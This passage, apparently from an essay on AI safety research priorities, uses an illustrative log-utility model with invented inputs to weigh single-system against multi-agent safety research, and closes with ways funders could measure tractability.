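Some projects are also useless below a certain size. If a realistic test environment costs $5 million, five teams with $1 million each could each build one that is too small. It would be better to pay for one and let many teams use it. Diversification works when the first dollars spent on a topic achieve the most, so for projects that achieve little until they are nearly complete, the field should finish a few instead of starting many.

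### An illustrative calculation

A simple model with invented inputs shows how beliefs about the future affect the best division of effort. Suppose there is a 40% chance that one system will dominate and a 60% chance that there will be many. Let *x* be the share of effort that goes to single-system research, and 1 − *x* the share that goes to multi-agent research.

Suppose also that the value of each kind of research grows with the logarithm of the effort spent on it. Doubling a team from 10 people to 20 then achieves as much as doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000. If each future needs only its own kind of research, the expected value is

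*V* = 0.4 ln *x* + 0.6 ln(1 − *x*).

At the best division, moving a little effort from one side to the other makes no difference, so 0.4/*x* = 0.6/(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 0.4. The share for single-system research equals the probability of a one-system future.

Multi-agent research may be harder, and the effect on the best split depends on how it is harder. If each doubling of effort achieves only half as much there, the 0.6 in the formula becomes 0.3, and the best single-system share rises from 40% to 0.4/0.7, or 57%. If multi-agent research instead needs twice as many people to reach any given result, the formula contains ln((1 − *x*)/2), which lowers the total by a constant and leaves the best share at 40%.

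A future with many systems may also need each of them to be safe, as Bostrom argued. Single-system research is then useful in both futures, and the formula becomes

*V* = 0.4 ln *x* + 0.6 (ln *x* + ln(1 − *x*)) = ln *x* + 0.6 ln(1 − *x*).

The best share for single-system research is now 1/(2 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of a one-system future. If *p* is 0.4, the share is 1/1.6, or 62.5%. Even someone who is sure that there will be many systems should give half the effort to single systems. The need for safe members therefore raises the share, but not to 100% unless *p* is 1.

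| Assumptions, with a 40% chance of a one-system future | Best share for single-system research |
|---|---|
| Each future needs only its own research | 40% |
| The same, but a doubling of multi-agent effort achieves half as much | 57% |
| A many-system future also needs safe members | 62.5% |
| Safe members needed, and a doubling of multi-agent effort achieves half as much | 77% |
| Both futures need both kinds of research | 50% |

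The last row applies if the dominant "system" is one company running millions of copies of a model, because that company would also need to understand how groups of copies behave. Only this row supports the equal investment Bariach and Law seem to want.

The model shows more clearly where the next researcher should work than how the field should ultimately divide its effort. Suppose 8% of current effort goes to multi-agent research, as a generous reading of Arb Research's count suggests, and 92% to single systems. If a many-system future also needs safe members, a little extra effort is worth 0.6/0.08 = 7.5 in multi-agent research, about seven times the 1/0.92 = 1.1 it is worth in single-system research. If doubling multi-agent effort achieves only half as much as assumed here, the advantage is still about three and a half times. The current division would be right only if doubling multi-agent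 effort achieved about a seventh as much as assumed.

Part of this advantage comes from the logarithm, which makes the first few researchers on any topic extremely valuable. But in practice, new researchers need experienced colleagues, test environments and computing power, so a tenfold increase in one year would probably waste much of the money.

Nobody knows the main inputs to this decision. The chance of a one-system future could be almost any number, since the speed of takeoff and the durability of a lead are so uncertain. It is also unclear whether a group of systems is safe only if all its members are safe, or whether most are enough. If most are enough, single-system research would reach its goal sooner in a many-system future, and an additional researcher might do more good by studying how safe systems can contain the unsafe ones.

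Tractability may be the easiest input to learn about. The new grants will pay several teams to work on similar problems, ideally in the same test environments. Funders could measure how often groups of agents fail before and after a remedy, and how much of the improvement remains when new models arrive. They could compare the cost with that of a similar improvement in a single model. This would replace one of the guesses with a rough measurement, though it would not show how tractable either kind of research will be for a superintelligence.
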